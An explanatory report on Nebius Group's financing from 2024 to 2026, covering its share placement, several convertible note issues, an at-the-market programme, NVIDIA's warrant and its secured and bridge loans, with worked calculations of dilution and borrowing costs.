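# How Nebius Group has raised capital: share placements, convertible notes and secured debt, 2024 to 2026

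## The sale of Yandex's Russian business and the December 2024 share placement

Nebius Group N.V. is an Amsterdam company that fills data centres with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models, and rents access to them through its own cloud software. It is what remained of Yandex, the Russian internet group, after Yandex sold its Russian business in July 2024. Customers' payments have not covered the cost of its data centres and chips. Nebius has made up the difference by selling shares, issuing notes that can convert into shares and, from July 2026, borrowing against assets. It began with a $700 million share sale in December 2024.

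### Cash from the split

Yandex had been listed on Nasdaq since 2011, but trading in its shares stopped in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Its Dutch parent company then sold the Russian operations for $5.4 billion, the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion began, according to TNW's *Nvidia, Accel back Netherlands-based AI firm Nebius in $700M deal*. The parent kept the businesses outside Russia and, according to dev.ua, took the name Nebius Group after the sale closed. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, became chief executive. Trading resumed on October 21, 2024, under the symbol NBIS.

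Nebius had less than the $5.4 billion to spend. It later said the cash on its balance sheet after the sale, net of tax and transaction costs, was $10.50 a share. With roughly 202 million shares outstanding, that is about $2.1 billion.

The remaining business was small compared with this sum. Nebius reported revenue of $117.5 million for 2024 and a net loss from continuing operations of $396.9 million. Besides the AI cloud, the group owned Avride, which develops self-driving vehicles, the data-labelling firm Toloka, the online school TripleTen and 28% of the database company ClickHouse. Avride also needed a lot of capital, and Nebius was looking for outside investors to share the cost.

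Nebius planned to invest more than $1 billion in its cloud business by mid-2025, according to its *Form 6-K* (2024) of November 19, a report that foreign companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company also announced its first American GPU cluster, in Kansas City, which would start with 5 megawatts of power and could expand to 40 megawatts, or about 35,000 GPUs. Talks on a second, larger American site were well advanced. Volozh told reporters that the company could invest beyond the first $1 billion, according to Marrow in *Nvidia among investors in $700 million capital raise by AI firm Nebius*.

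Nebius could probably have covered that first billion with its own cash, but not much more, because it was losing money and its shareholders had approved a share buyback that might have taken another $850 million. Borrowing on a large scale would also have been hard. Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report for 2024, described most of the company's customer engagements to date as relatively short-term, which gave lenders little assured income to rely on. The report also warned that growth would depend on raising more equity or debt, which might not be available on acceptable terms.

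### The terms of the placement

On December 2, 2024, Nebius announced that it had agreed to sell 33,333,334 Class A shares at $21.00 each, for a total of $700 million. Class A shares are Nebius's ordinary shares, which trade on Nasdaq and carry one vote each. Nebius also has Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and do not trade on Nasdaq. A trust for Volozh and members of his family holds most of the Class B shares.

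The December 2024 share sale was a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors instead of the public. American law lets a company sell shares this way without first registering them with the SEC, provided that it does not advertise the offer and that the buyers are accredited investors, a category for institutions and wealthy individuals. Buyers cannot freely resell unregistered shares in the United States, so Nebius promised to file a resale registration statement, which would lift this restriction, after publishing its 2024 annual report. It filed that report on April 30, 2025, so the buyers had to wait almost five months before Nebius was due to start registering their shares for resale.

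Goldman Sachs was the only placement agent, the bank that finds the investors and arranges the sale. It was also advising Nebius on a wider review of its strategic options. Matt Weigand, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, received observer rights, which let him follow board meetings without a vote. The board said it would nominate him as a director at the 2025 annual meeting.

The sale closed on December 12. According to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2024) of that date, the shares sold were treasury shares, which are a company's own shares that it holds itself and that do not count as outstanding. Nebius kept another 126.6 million Class A shares in treasury, equal to more than half of all its shares then outstanding.

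### Who bought the shares

Nebius named three investors: Accel, the chip maker NVIDIA and certain accounts managed by the fund manager Orbis. It called the sale oversubscribed but did not say how much each investor bought. Later ownership filings provide part of this information.

NVIDIA's purchase is the easiest to establish. NVIDIA's *Form 13F Information Table* for the end of 2024, part of a quarterly report of shareholdings that large investors file with the SEC, lists 1,190,476 Nebius shares. At the placement price of $21.00, these would have cost almost exactly $25 million, so they almost certainly came from the placement. NVIDIA supplied under 4% of the money, although press headlines put its name first and TNW described the deal as led by NVIDIA, Accel and Orbis. It invested far more in Nebius in 2026, when it put in $2 billion. Volozh told Bloomberg that the 2024 deal was "not about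 the GPUs", though he hoped the close relationship would influence the company's supply of them.

The evidence for Accel is less direct. One of its funds held 4,580,952 shares at the end of June 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Nebius Group N.V*, and a second held 2,251,905 at the end of that year, according to MarketBeat's *Accel Leaders 3 Associates LP makes new investment in Nebius Group NV* (2026). The sizes of the holdings suggest that both came from the placement. At $21.00 a share they come to $96.2 million and $47.29 million, round sums that would be an odd coincidence if the funds had bought on the market, where the share price was around $84 at the end of 2025. MarketBeat, however, treats the second holding as a purchase in the last quarter of 2025. If both stakes do come from the placement, Accel invested at least $143 million, nearly six times as much as NVIDIA. That would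 fit dev.ua's account, which names Weigand as the investor who led the round.

Orbis was probably the largest buyer of the three, but its purchase is the hardest to estimate. It held 15.7 million Class A shares at the end of 2024. CapEdge lists 3.06 million in mid-2024, under the name Orbis Allan Gray. Buying the additional shares, about 12.6 million, would have cost $265 million at the placement price, though Orbis may have bought some of them on Nasdaq after trading resumed. Even if Orbis bought all of them in the placement, more than a third of the $700 million must have come from other Accel funds or from investors Nebius did not name.

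### A premium or a discount

Nebius described $21.00 as a premium of approximately 3% over the volume-weighted average price since October 21, meaning the average price of every share traded over those six weeks. The premium implies an average of about $20.40.

The more usual comparison is with the last closing price before the announcement, on Friday, November 29. NVIDIA valued its holding at $27.70 a share at the end of December, and the price history *Nebius Group (NBIS)* records a rise of 26.0% over that month. Dividing $27.70 by 1.26 gives an estimated November 29 close of $21.98. The placement price of $21.00 was about 4.5%, or 98 cents a share, below that estimate.

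The company's figure is correct as calculated, but it makes the deal look better than it was. At the last closing price, the same shares would have been worth about $33 million more. Some discount was to be expected, because Nebius could hardly have sold 33 million shares on the market at that price and the buyers could not freely resell their shares for months.

### The abandoned buyback

The same day, the board also dropped the idea of a share buyback. In August 2024, before trading had resumed, shareholders had authorised the company to buy back up to 81 million Class A shares at no more than $10.50 each.

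The buyback's $10.50 price limit was the cash per share left over from the Russian sale. A holder who sold at that price would have received a proportional part of the cash and nothing for the AI business, and Nebius noted that the figure did not indicate what that business was worth. At full size, the buyback would have cost $850 million and removed about 40% of the outstanding shares.

John Boynton, the chairman, explained that the buyback authorisation was meant for legacy shareholders who did not want to stay invested in the new business but could not sell their shares while trading was suspended. Since October they had been able to sell on Nasdaq for more than the company would have paid in the buyback. The board also thought shareholders would benefit more if the cash was invested in AI infrastructure.

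Boynton's first point is hard to dispute. The average price since October 21 was almost twice the $10.50 limit, and nobody who could get $22 on the exchange would have sold to the company for $10.50. Holders who wanted to leave therefore lost nothing useful to them on December 2. They gave up only a possible buyer if the price later fell below $10.50, and the authorisation allowed the company to buy but did not oblige it to.

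The choice between a buyback and a placement mattered more to shareholders who kept their shares. A full buyback would have cut the share count to about 121 million, raising a 1% stake to almost 1.7% of a company with $850 million less to spend. The placement reduced the same stake to 0.86% of a company with $700 million more. Nebius had been holding about half of its market value in cash, which is fairly safe for shareholders. The board now planned to spend that cash on data centres and chips, and the return would depend on demand for AI computing.

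### How much the placement diluted existing holders

Dilution is the drop in existing holders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. Selling treasury shares has the same effect, because shares don't count as outstanding while the company holds them. Nebius had 235,454,418 shares outstanding after the closing. Subtracting the 33,333,334 it had just sold gives 202,121,084 before the deal.

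| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 166,422,410 | 199,755,744 |
| Class B shares | 35,698,674 | 35,698,674 |
| All shares outstanding | 202,121,084 | 235,454,418 |
| Votes | 523,409,150 | 556,742,484 |
| Stake of a holder with 1 million Class A shares | 0.495% | 0.425% |
| The same holder's part of the votes | 0.191% | 0.180% |

The company sold shares equal to 16.5% of the number previously outstanding, which gave the buyers 14.2% of the new total. Existing holders were therefore diluted by 14.2%, meaning each holder's percentage stake shrank by that proportion of its previous size. These figures count Class A and Class B shares together because both classes receive the same dividends, whatever their voting rights.

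Voting power shifted less because Class B shares, which have ten votes each, carry most of the votes. The new shares carried only 6.0% of the votes. The trust for Volozh and his family held 30,786,700 Class B shares in March 2025. If it held the same number in December 2024, its voting power fell from 58.8% to 55.3%, still a majority.

Other shareholders could not take part in the placement, so they had to buy more shares on the market if they wanted to keep the same percentage of the company. Dutch law normally gives shareholders a pre-emptive right, a first claim on newly issued shares in proportion to what they own, but a company can limit or exclude that right, as Nebius explains in its annual report.

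The placement reduced the earlier holders' percentage ownership but raised the amount of cash per share, because the buyers paid roughly twice the cash value of a share. Nebius ended 2024 with $2,449.6 million in cash, or about $10.39 for each share outstanding. Without the placement, and leaving fees aside, it would have had about $1,750 million, or $8.64 a share. Whether the exchange was good for the earlier holders depends on what the AI business was worth. The price of $21.00 a share valued the company at $4.2 billion before the new money, including at least $2.1 billion for the operating businesses and the ClickHouse stake.

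### The narrower revenue target

With the new money and the unspent buyback funds, Nebius narrowed its target for annualised run-rate revenue by the end of 2025 to between $750 million and $1 billion. The lower end had been $500 million, as Marrow reported. Annualised run-rate revenue is the revenue of a period's last month multiplied by twelve.

Because the measure is based on a single month's revenue, it can be far above what customers pay over the year. To reach the range, Nebius needed revenue of between $62.5 million and $83.3 million in December 2025 alone. In its shareholder letter for the first quarter, Nebius (2025) gave the run rate of the core infrastructure business as $249 million at the end of March 2025, or just under $21 million for the month. Nebius then had nine months to triple that figure to reach the lower end of the range, or quadruple it to reach the upper end. April's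 run rate was about $310 million.

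## The 2025 convertible notes and the share sale after the Microsoft contract

Nebius's run-rate revenue could grow only as fast as it installed new GPUs, and these cost far more than customers were paying. In the first half of 2025, the company had revenue of $156.0 million and spent $1,054.5 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, more than it had raised in the December 2024 placement. Both first-half figures come from subtracting third-quarter results from the nine-month results that Nebius published in November. On June 2, 2025, Nebius returned to investors to borrow $1 billion through convertible notes.

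### How the June 2025 notes work

A convertible note is interest-paying debt that the holder can exchange for shares at a rate set when the note is issued. The holder can profit by converting if the share price rises far enough, and is otherwise still owed the money. Because of this option, investors accept a lower interest rate, which suits a company that is short of cash now and expects its shares to be worth more later.

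Nebius sold $500 million of convertible notes at 2.00% interest, due in June 2029, and another $500 million at 3.00%, due in June 2031. Both series are unsecured, so holders have no claim on any particular data centre or GPU if the company fails to pay. Goldman Sachs was again the only placement agent, and only large institutions could buy the notes.

Each $1,000 of original principal converts into 19.4363 Class A shares, which makes the conversion price $51.45 per share. Nebius shares had last traded at $36.75, so the conversion premium was 40%.

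Unlike ordinary convertible notes, the June 2025 notes repay more than the investor lent. Holders who do not convert receive 120% of the original principal at maturity on the notes due 2029 and 125% on those due 2031. This larger sum is the accreted principal, meaning the original principal plus an amount that grows on a set schedule until maturity. The number of shares a holder receives on conversion is based on each $1,000 of original principal, so it does not increase as the debt grows.

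Take one $1,000 note due 2029 and leave interest aside. At maturity its holder can have either 19.4363 shares or $1,200.

| Share price at maturity | Value of 19.4363 shares | Accreted principal | Better choice for the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $777 | $1,200 | Take the cash |
| $55 | $1,069 | $1,200 | Take the cash |
| $100 | $1,944 | $1,200 | Convert |

At a share price of $55, which is above the conversion price, a holder who converted would receive shares worth $131 less than the $1,200 repayment. The shares are worth more than the repayment only above $61.74, which is $1,200 divided by the 19.4363 shares received for each note. This effective conversion price was 68% above the share price when Nebius sold the notes. For the notes due 2031, which repay $1,250, the effective conversion price is $64.31, or 75% above the share price at the sale.

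### What the borrowing costs

The 2% interest rate greatly understates what the notes due 2029 cost. Over four years a $1,000 note pays $80 in interest, in eight instalments of $10, and then $200 on top of the original principal. The true annual cost is the rate at which all these payments, discounted to the day of issue, add up to the $1,000 that Nebius received:

1,000 = 10/(1 + r) + 10/(1 + r)² + … + 10/(1 + r)⁸ + 1,200/(1 + r)⁸

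Here r is the half-year rate, because Nebius pays interest twice a year. It comes to about 3.23%, or roughly 6.5% a year before fees. The notes due 2031 have a higher interest rate, a larger final payment and a longer term, and also work out at about 6.5% a year.

The structure still benefits Nebius, which pays only $25 million a year in interest on the whole $1 billion. The other $225 million falls due at maturity, by which time the data centres should be earning money. Volozh described the low interest burden as a competitive advantage. It helps cash flow in the early years, but Nebius has only postponed much of the cost.

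Nebius spreads the extra principal over the life of the notes as interest expense, and adds some of that expense to the recorded cost of its data centres and equipment. It leaves the expense out of its adjusted net loss, which companies calculate by their own rules, on the grounds that the payment comes much later than the results. The expense was only $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, including part of the issue costs, but it will grow. The unadjusted figure is therefore a better guide to the company's borrowing costs.

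If the notes stay outstanding until maturity and Nebius pays in full, they will cost it at least 6.5% a year, because a holder converts only when the shares are worth more than the accreted principal. With the shares at $100, the note due 2029 would have earned its holder almost 20% a year. Nebius could settle the conversion in shares and pay no cash beyond the interest, but its other shareholders would then own less of the company. They would still be better off than if Nebius had raised the money by selling shares at $36.75, which would have taken 27.2 shares for every $1,000 instead of 19.4.

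### Early redemption and the choice of cash or shares

Holders can convert freely only in the last two months before maturity. Before that, they can convert only under certain conditions, such as a share price well above the effective conversion price. If a "fundamental change" (a term that usually covers takeovers) occurs, they can demand cash equal to the accreted principal at that date.

When holders convert, Nebius chooses whether to pay in shares, cash or both. With the shares at $100, it could settle the note in the example with 19.4363 shares, about $1,944 in cash, or a mix such as $1,000 in cash and 9.4 shares. Paying cash avoids dilution, but the higher the share price, the more cash Nebius would need. If it settled every June 2025 note in shares at the original rate, it would issue 19.4 million shares.

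The company can also redeem the notes early, from December 10, 2026, for those due 2029 and from June 10, 2027, for those due 2031. It may do so only if the share price has stayed for a set period at 130% or more of the conversion price, adjusted upward for accretion. For the notes due 2029 this threshold rises from about $67 at issue to about $80 at maturity. (In its June announcement Nebius wrote "conversion rate", which taken literally would put the threshold near $25, below the share price at issue. It evidently meant the conversion price, the wording it used in September.)

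Redemption pays holders the principal accreted to date, but they may convert their notes into shares first. Above the threshold, those shares are worth at least 30% more than the cash, so nearly all holders would convert. In practice, the right to redeem lets Nebius turn the debt into shares before maturity and stop paying interest on it. In August 2026, before the first redemption date, Nebius agreed to exchange $800 million of the June 2025 notes for about 15.8 million shares, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nebius Group's Upsized $5.75 Billion Convertible Senior Notes Offering* (2026), a notice from a law firm that worked on the deal.

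### The Microsoft contract

On September 8, 2025, Nebius announced that it would supply Microsoft with dedicated computing capacity from a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. The contract was worth $17.4 billion over several years and could rise to $19.4 billion. The lower figure was almost 150 times the company's 2024 revenue.

Most of that revenue was a long way off. Nebius had to equip the site and buy the GPUs before Microsoft could use them, and it was to hand over the capacity in stages. It delivered the first in November 2025, with more than half of the rest due in the second half of 2026, and expected a full year's revenue from the contract only in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. (By the summer of 2026 the Vineland site was also waiting for local approval of a revised layout.)

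Nebius did not have enough cash to wait that long. It had $1,753.8 million at the end of June 2025, including a small amount of restricted cash, and spent $955.5 million on equipment and other long-lived assets over the next three months. At that pace, the cash would have run out in less than six months, even without additional spending for the Microsoft contract.

To close the gap, Nebius planned to use cash from the Microsoft contract and to borrow against it "in the near term", on terms that would benefit from Microsoft's credit standing. A lender would be relying largely on Microsoft's ability to pay, which removed the main obstacle Nebius had faced a year earlier, when most of its customers had short-term contracts.

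Nebius's operations brought in $834 million in cash in the last quarter of 2025, mostly from upfront payments under long-term agreements, which by then included one with Meta. But the company did not complete its first secured borrowing until July 2026.

Nebius had also said on September 8 that it was weighing other financing to grow "significantly faster" than planned. Two days later it set the terms of a combined sale of notes and shares. It could act this quickly because it had filed a shelf registration with the SEC on May 2, two days after its annual report. A shelf registration lets a company sell securities to the public later without a new review each time.

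Nebius probably raised the money when it did mainly because of the Microsoft contract, but the contract does not explain the full amount. The company listed computing hardware, land, data centres and general corporate purposes as uses for the proceeds, and did not set aside any of the money for Microsoft. Volozh had presented the contract largely as a way to speed up growth in the cloud business that serves other customers.

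### The September 2025 notes and shares

Nebius first offered $2 billion of notes alongside $1 billion of Class A shares. By the time it priced the deal on September 10, it had increased the note offering to $2.75 billion and left the share sale unchanged. The notes again came in two equal series, 1.00% notes due in September 2030 and 2.75% notes due in September 2032.

The shares sold for $92.50 each. Nebius set the conversion price of both series 50% above that, at $138.75, so a $1,000 note converts into 7.2072 shares. If holders do not convert, Nebius repays 115% of the original principal on both series, which puts the effective conversion price at $159.56.

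The banks handling each sale also received an over-allotment option, the right to buy a set extra amount shortly after pricing. They could buy up to $412.5 million more of the notes and $150 million more of the shares. They used both options in full, but the notices confirming this came out a week apart, which is why reported totals differ.

The banks used the note option first, so the notes already totaled about $3.16 billion when the sales closed on September 15, as TechIntelPro's *Nebius Group Closes $4.2B Share & Notes Offerings* (2025) reported. Morgan Lewis (2025), the law firm that advised Nebius, therefore put the total at approximately $4.2 billion. On September 22, Nebius announced that the banks had also bought the additional 1,621,621 shares, which brought the share sale to $1.15 billion and the total to about $4.3 billion. The company's cash flow statement for the quarter confirms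 both amounts, with $3,162.5 million from notes and $1,150.0 million from shares. Nebius had expected to keep about $4.2 billion after fees and expenses if the banks used both options.

### How the two note issues compare

| | June 2025 notes | September 2025 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original principal | $1,000 million | $3,162.5 million |
| Interest rate | 2.00% (due 2029), 3.00% (due 2031) | 1.00% (due 2030), 2.75% (due 2032) |
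| Share price used for the premium | $36.75 | $92.50 |
| Conversion price | $51.45 | $138.75 |
| Conversion premium | 40% | 50% |
| Accreted principal at maturity | 120% (due 2029), 125% (due 2031) | 115% |
| Effective conversion price | $61.74 (due 2029), $64.31 (due 2031) | $159.56 |
| Annual cost if not converted, before fees | about 6.5% for both | about 3.8% (due 2030), 4.6% (due 2032) |
| Total accreted principal at maturity | $1,225 million | $3,637 million |
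| Shares issued if all notes convert | 19.4 million | 22.8 million |

In September Nebius borrowed more than three times as much as in June, but the new notes could be converted into only 17% more shares. This was almost entirely because the share price had risen to two and a half times its level at the end of May. The higher conversion premium had a small effect. At a 40% premium, each $1,000 of September notes would have converted into 7.7 shares instead of 7.2.

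The cost of the notes if holders never convert also fell, by two to almost three percentage points. Investors may have seen Nebius as a safer borrower now that it had a long contract with Microsoft. They may also have valued the right to convert more highly after the shares had risen so steeply. Both factors probably contributed, but their effects cannot be separated using the published terms.

The September 2025 notes protect investors from early redemption for longer than the June notes. Nebius cannot redeem them until September 20, 2028, three years after issue, except after certain tax changes. The June buyers had 18 months of protection on one series and two years on the other. The September buyers can therefore keep their notes for longer, benefiting if the share price rises while remaining entitled to the accreted principal if it falls.

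### Why Nebius sold shares as well

Neither sale depended on the other, and demand for the notes was so strong that Nebius might have tried to raise all the money by selling notes. The two simplest alternatives show what it would have gained and lost.

Nebius's combination of shares and notes added 12.4 million shares immediately, about 5% of those outstanding at the end of September, and could add up to 22.8 million more on conversion. If no noteholders convert, Nebius will have to repay $3.6 billion. Raising the full $4.3 billion by selling shares at $92.50 would have added 46.6 million shares immediately and left nothing to repay. Raising it all from notes on the September terms would have added no shares at first and at most 31.1 million on conversion, but Nebius would have had to repay almost $5 billion if the share price stayed low.

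The share sale therefore helped protect Nebius against a fall in its share price. When a company's shares fall, holders of its convertible notes ask for cash instead of shares, and the company is likely to have trouble borrowing that cash. Nebius never has to repay the $1.15 billion it raised from the share sale. The sale also gave noteholders some protection, since creditors rank ahead of shareholders if a company fails, and this may have made the larger note issue easier to sell.

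That protection meant more dilution for existing shareholders, because Nebius sold each share at $92.50, a third less than the notes' conversion price of $138.75. In June, Volozh had spoken of minimising dilution while staying disciplined about debt, and the September combination of shares and notes was a compromise between the two.

### The at-the-market programme

Nebius held $4.8 billion in cash at the end of September 2025, but on November 11 it said it would raise more money to pay for growth in 2026 and 2027, using at least three sources: corporate debt, borrowing against assets, and equity. For the equity, it announced an at-the-market programme of up to 25 million Class A shares, about 10% of all shares then outstanding.

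An at-the-market programme is a standing arrangement to sell new shares gradually at the market price. The company decides when and how many to sell, and a bank sells them in ordinary trading on the exchange. This avoids a single large sale, for which buyers would expect a discount, and the company can stop whenever the price is unattractive. Shareholders learn how many shares the company has sold only afterwards. Nebius promised to remain "dilution-sensitive", but that promise set no minimum price and no limit below the full 25 million shares.

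On its results call in February 2026, Nebius's management said that the company had not yet sold any shares through the programme and had no concrete plans to do so soon. Management expected cash flow, including customers' upfront payments, to cover around 60% or more of that year's capital spending.

Nebius made its first sales under the programme in the second quarter of 2026, issuing 12.7 million shares at an average of $224 and raising about $2.8 billion, according to Zhitong Finance's *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. The sales used just over half the programme and brought in more than twice as much as the September 2025 share sale, from almost the same number of shares. Waiting benefited shareholders, because the same 12.7 million shares would have raised about $1.1 billion at the end-2025 price of around $84.

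At the end of June 2026, Nebius could still sell 12.3 million shares under the programme. Its chief financial officer, Dado Alonso, described the programme as one option among several and did not commit to using the rest.

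## The 2026 financings: NVIDIA's warrant, larger note issues and secured debt

Nebius's capital spending was $7.30 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $15.43 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's results. The $2.8 billion that Nebius raised through its at-the-market programme would have covered about five weeks of spending at the third-quarter rate. To pay for its capital spending, the company raised $2 billion from NVIDIA, sold about $10 billion of convertible notes and began to borrow against its assets.

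### Capital spending and customer prepayments

Nebius raised its 2026 capital spending plan twice during the year. In March it told Reuters that customer prepayments, largely from Microsoft and Meta, would fund 60% of its growth, and that equity and debt would fund the rest (Sterling, 2026, *Nebius says "well-funded" for AI race after closing $4.3 billion debt raise*). The first row of this table applies that 60% to the spending planned at the time.

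| Guidance given in | Capital spending in 2026 | Customer prepayments in 2026 | Left to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $16–20 billion | $9.6–12 billion (60%) | $6.4–8 billion |
| August 2026 | $20–25 billion | more than $9 billion | about $11–16 billion |
| November 2026 | about $27 billion | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |

Prepayments have been close to the dollar amount in the March plan. But spending has grown so much that prepayments now cover about 37% of it, and the amount Nebius must fund from other sources has more than doubled.

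When customers prepay for computing capacity, Nebius can spend the money on GPUs. Nebius pays no interest and issues no shares, but it owes the customers the capacity. This obligation grew from $16.3 million at the end of 2024 to almost $6.0 billion in June 2026, according to *Nebius Group N.V. (NASDAQ: NBIS)* (2026), an equity research note compiled from SEC filings. Nebius's operations brought in $4.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and all but $109 million came from the increase in prepayments.

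Newer contracts are better in this respect. About 70% of the deals Nebius signed in the second quarter included upfront payments, which covered an estimated 50% to 60% of the related spending, according to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group reports 454 revenue growth in Q2 2026* (2026). For qualifying contracts signed in the third quarter, upfront payments covered more than 100% of the related spending. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Plans $40-$45 Billion In 2027 Capital Spending* (Prior, 2026) reported that prepayments exceeded all capital spending in the quarter. That is a much stronger claim than the company's ratio, which covers only the spending tied to those new contracts.

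### NVIDIA's $2 billion warrant

On March 10, 2026, Nebius sold NVIDIA a pre-funded warrant, a right to receive shares that the buyer pays for almost entirely in advance. NVIDIA paid $2 billion for the right to 21,065,936 Class A shares, or $94.94 each. It must pay a further $0.0001 a share, about $2,107, to receive them. Nebius pays no interest on the $2 billion and never has to return it, so the warrant works much like a share sale. NVIDIA agreed not to sell during a six-month lock-up.

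Nebius shares closed at $116.33 a week later, 23% above the price NVIDIA had paid, though NVIDIA's investment may have helped to lift them.

In July, NVIDIA disclosed a 9.3% stake in Nebius. That figure must include the warrant's shares as if NVIDIA already held them, because the ordinary shares it has owned since 2024 were less than 0.5% of the company. The figure also appears to leave out the Class B shares. NVIDIA's combined holding was about 7.6% of all shares, counting the 271.9 million outstanding at the end of June and those under the warrant.

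NVIDIA also makes the GPUs that Nebius buys, so some of the $2 billion will return to it as sales. The deal can be seen as a sign of confidence from a well-informed investor, since NVIDIA sells to nearly every AI cloud and knows what they are ordering. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that demand for these companies was overwhelming and that they lacked the working capital to grow, as reported in 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)获花旗35亿美元贷款 黄仁勋口中的AI云扩产“钱荒”迎来转机* (2026). If Huang is right, NVIDIA's money let Nebius meet demand that already existed. Meta's five-year contract worth up to $27 billion, signed in the same month as the warrant sale, supports this view.

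Sceptics say NVIDIA is helping to pay for its own sales. If Nebius spent the whole $2 billion on NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA would earn its usual profit on them and still hold the warrant. If Nebius shares later fell to half the purchase price, NVIDIA would lose $1 billion on the warrant, but its profit on the chips would offset much of that. NVIDIA's investment is therefore weaker evidence of Nebius's value than the same sum from a fund that sells nothing to Nebius and would bear the full loss. Nebius is not an isolated case, since NVIDIA had $25 billion of commitments to equity investments by August 2026.

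The sceptics' argument explains only a small part of Nebius's growth. NVIDIA's $2 billion is about 7% of planned 2026 spending, and Microsoft and Meta can pay for their contracts from their own profitable businesses. The argument applies more to the AI developers among Nebius's customers, many of which lose money and prepay with investors' cash. If those investors cut their funding, Nebius could lose prepayments and find it harder to raise capital at the same time.

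### The March and August 2026 notes

A week after the NVIDIA deal, Nebius offered $3.75 billion of convertible notes and increased the offering to $4.0 billion when it set the terms. The bank handling the sale had a separate over-allotment option on each of the two series. It used the $337.5 million option on the notes due 2031 in full before the sale closed on March 20. Nebius announced the new total of $4.3375 billion that day.

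The $262.5 million option on the notes due 2033 stayed open until April 1. The company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 includes exactly $4,337.5 million from convertible notes, so the bank evidently let the option lapse.

In August, Nebius increased its next offering from $4.5 billion to $5.0 billion, and the banks bought a further $750 million under their options, bringing the total to $5.75 billion, the company's largest financing so far. All four series are unsecured and, like the 2025 notes, repay more than the original principal if holders do not convert.

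| | March notes due 2031 | March notes due 2033 | August notes due 2030 | August notes due 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original principal | $2,587.5 million | $1,750 million | $3,450 million | $2,300 million |
| Interest rate | 1.25% | 2.625% | 0.50% | 4.50% |
| Share price used for the premium | $116.33 | $116.33 | $223.90 | $223.90 |
| Conversion price | $183.22 | $180.31 | $313.46 | $324.65 |
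| Conversion premium | 57.5% | 55% | 40% | 45% |
| Accreted principal at maturity | 120% | 120% | 110% | 125% |
| Effective conversion price | $219.86 | $216.37 | $344.81 | $405.81 |
| Effective price above the share price | 89% | 86% | 54% | 81% |
| Annual cost if not converted, before fees | about 4.8% | about 5.0% | about 2.9% | about 6.9% |
| Total accreted principal at maturity | $3,105 million | $2,100 million | $3,795 million | $2,875 million |
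| Shares issued if all notes convert | 14.1 million | 9.7 million | 11.0 million | 7.1 million |

The annual costs for the August notes assume terms of exactly four and eight years. (Sterling's report that the March notes convert at roughly 90% above the share price refers to the effective conversion price. The conversion premium itself was 55% to 57.5%.)

Of the notes Nebius issued in March, those due 2033 cost only about 0.2 percentage points more a year than those due 2031 and have a slightly lower conversion price. In August, by contrast, four more years added about four percentage points.

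Part of that difference comes from the conversion terms. Holders of the August notes due 2030 gain from converting once the shares have risen 54%, a much smaller rise than the March notes required. In exchange, they accepted almost no interest and a small final payment. The notes are very cheap debt for Nebius if its shares do badly, but if the shares do well, Nebius gives up more of the gain than it would have on the March terms.

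Buyers of the notes due 2034 need the shares to rise 81% within eight years. They got 4.50% interest and the largest final payment of the four series, even though a longer conversion right is normally worth more and should have reduced the interest they wanted. They probably doubted that lending to such a young company for eight years was safe. If they never convert, these notes will cost Nebius more than the ones it issued in June 2025, when it was much smaller.

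Nebius had a good reason to pay for the longer maturity, because about $1.8 billion of its September 2025 notes, including accretion, was already due in 2030. If nobody converts, the August notes bring that year's total to $5.6 billion, more than in any other year. The total would have been above $8 billion if Nebius had sold all $5.75 billion of the August notes with a 2030 maturity on the same terms.

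Nebius recorded $119.1 million of interest expense in the second quarter of 2026, before it issued the August notes. The interest payable on its notes was about $41 million a quarter, and accretion probably accounts for most of the difference.

### The July 2026 secured loan

Nebius had planned since September 2025 to borrow against its customer contracts. It first did so on July 17, 2026, with a loan of about $775 million. The loan is secured, which means that if Nebius defaults, the lender has a claim on particular assets, in this case GPUs that Nebius had already installed and the income from one customer's contract. Nebius did not name the customer but said the customer had an investment-grade credit rating, meaning that rating agencies consider it unlikely to default.

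The loan matures on October 31, 2030, and the interest rate is 2.50 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight dollar loans backed by US Treasury securities. Unlike the interest on the notes, this rate moves with the market. Nebius described the full amount as raised. It said that the loan and the customer's payments together would more than cover the cost of the GPUs, and that because the GPUs were already running, it could spend the money on capacity for other customers.

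The borrowers are two subsidiaries, one in Delaware and one in Finland, according to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group secures 775 million debt facility for AI cloud infrastructure*. They must keep their cash flow at no less than 1.15 times the interest and principal due. The parent company guarantees the debt only in limited cases, such as misconduct by the borrowers. If the project failed for ordinary reasons, the lenders could take the GPUs and the contract income but generally could not pursue the parent for the rest.

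The customer's credit standing explains much of the low rate, so the loan is weak evidence of what Nebius would pay on its own. CoreWeave, a larger American competitor, agreed in August to pay 5.50 points over SOFR on one of its loans. *Nebius Group N.V. (NASDAQ: NBIS)* nonetheless treats the gap as a sign that Nebius can borrow more cheaply than its competitors.

Nebius said it could repeat the structure of the July loan and expected to borrow more at similar rates against more than $40 billion of other contracts, but its next secured loan was quite different.

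### The Citi facility

On October 17, Nebius signed a $3.5 billion secured facility with Citibank and announced it five days later. The facility is a bridge loan, meaning one the borrower intends to replace with longer-term financing. It lasts 364 days, until October 16, 2027, and Nebius can repay it early without a penalty.

*Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes the terms from Nebius's SEC filings. Interest starts at 2.75 percentage points above Term SOFR, a version of the benchmark fixed in advance for a set period. This margin rises by 0.25 points every 90 days to a maximum of 3.50, subject to other adjustments. If Nebius drew the full amount on the first day and kept it to the end, the margin alone would cost about $110 million, compared with about $97 million without the increases. That difference is small enough that the pressure to refinance comes mainly from the deadline.

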